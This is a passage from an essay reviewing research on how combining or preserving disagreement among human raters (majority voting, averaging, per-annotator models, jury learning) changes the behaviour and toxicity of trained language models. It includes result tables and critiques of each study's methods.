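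Muhumuza and colleagues got more discouraging results with hate speech. They trained one model on majority labels, one on the proportion of each label a post received, and one with a separate output for each of 106 workers. They averaged the predictions from these outputs.

| Training method | Matches the majority on agreed posts | Matches the majority on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive |
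|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Proportions of labels | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate output per worker | 83% | 55% | 50% |

The researchers conclude that training methods can't recover what majority voting discards, so developers need to change how they collect labels. But the researchers used the majority's label as the correct answer even on disputed posts, so a model that had learned the minority's view perfectly would have scored badly. Averaging the 106 outputs also recombined the views that the method had kept apart. The improvement in confidence is easier to interpret, because a moderator can send an uncertain case to a person for review.

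In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), researchers trained models to identify moral values in tweets. As they gave the models more capacity to represent individual annotators, the models predicted individual labels better and combined labels worse. A developer who tested only against combined labels would therefore have chosen the model that was worst at predicting individual annotators' labels.

Even if all the views are kept, someone must still decide what the chatbot should say. In jury learning, which Coyne describes as an example of the authority model, the developer chooses which groups of people decide and in what proportions. This makes the choice visible but doesn't remove it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining preferences is neutral between values, and that models should adapt to each user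 instead. That might suit the grandmother question, where two families could reasonably receive different advice, but not a rule about insults on a public website, which has to be the same for everyone.

None of these methods undoes earlier influence on the raters. If half the raters adopted a model's suggestion, a dataset that keeps every label would still record the resulting 30–70 split. Developers who want to preserve disagreement must therefore also collect the labels independently.

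### From procedure to trained model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing how a consensus procedure affects a trained model's behaviour. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to use five-point scales to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven small language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

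| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 50% more than majority voting did and six times as much as requiring unanimity did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information about safety.

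Part of the difference probably comes from the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses, and a unanimity rule would leave roughly 260 of those responses. Unanimity may therefore have done poorly only because 260 examples are too few. Averaging and majority voting used the same number of responses, though, so the amount of data can't explain the gap between them.

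The researchers broke ties at random when there was no majority, as when two raters disagreed or three raters gave three different ratings. With about three raters and five options, this must have happened often. "Majority vote" in this experiment was therefore partly a random choice of rater, which might explain why the two methods performed almost equally. Averaging ratings of 1, 2 and 5 gives a moderate score, while choosing one at random may give an extreme score. Averaging may have done better because it reduced this noise, not because it protected minority views.

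Ali and colleagues also trained models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers (by 0.035) than models trained on men's. Whose labels a developer keeps can therefore change what a model does, so screening out a group of raters plausibly would too. But the researchers didn't test screening by agreement, discussion or expert adjudication, and no published study appears to have measured how any of these affects a model's moral behaviour.

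Their toxicity measure covered rudeness, threats and attacks on groups. A chatbot can politely recommend either the white lie or the truth to the grandmother's family, so a toxicity score wouldn't show which view its training had removed.
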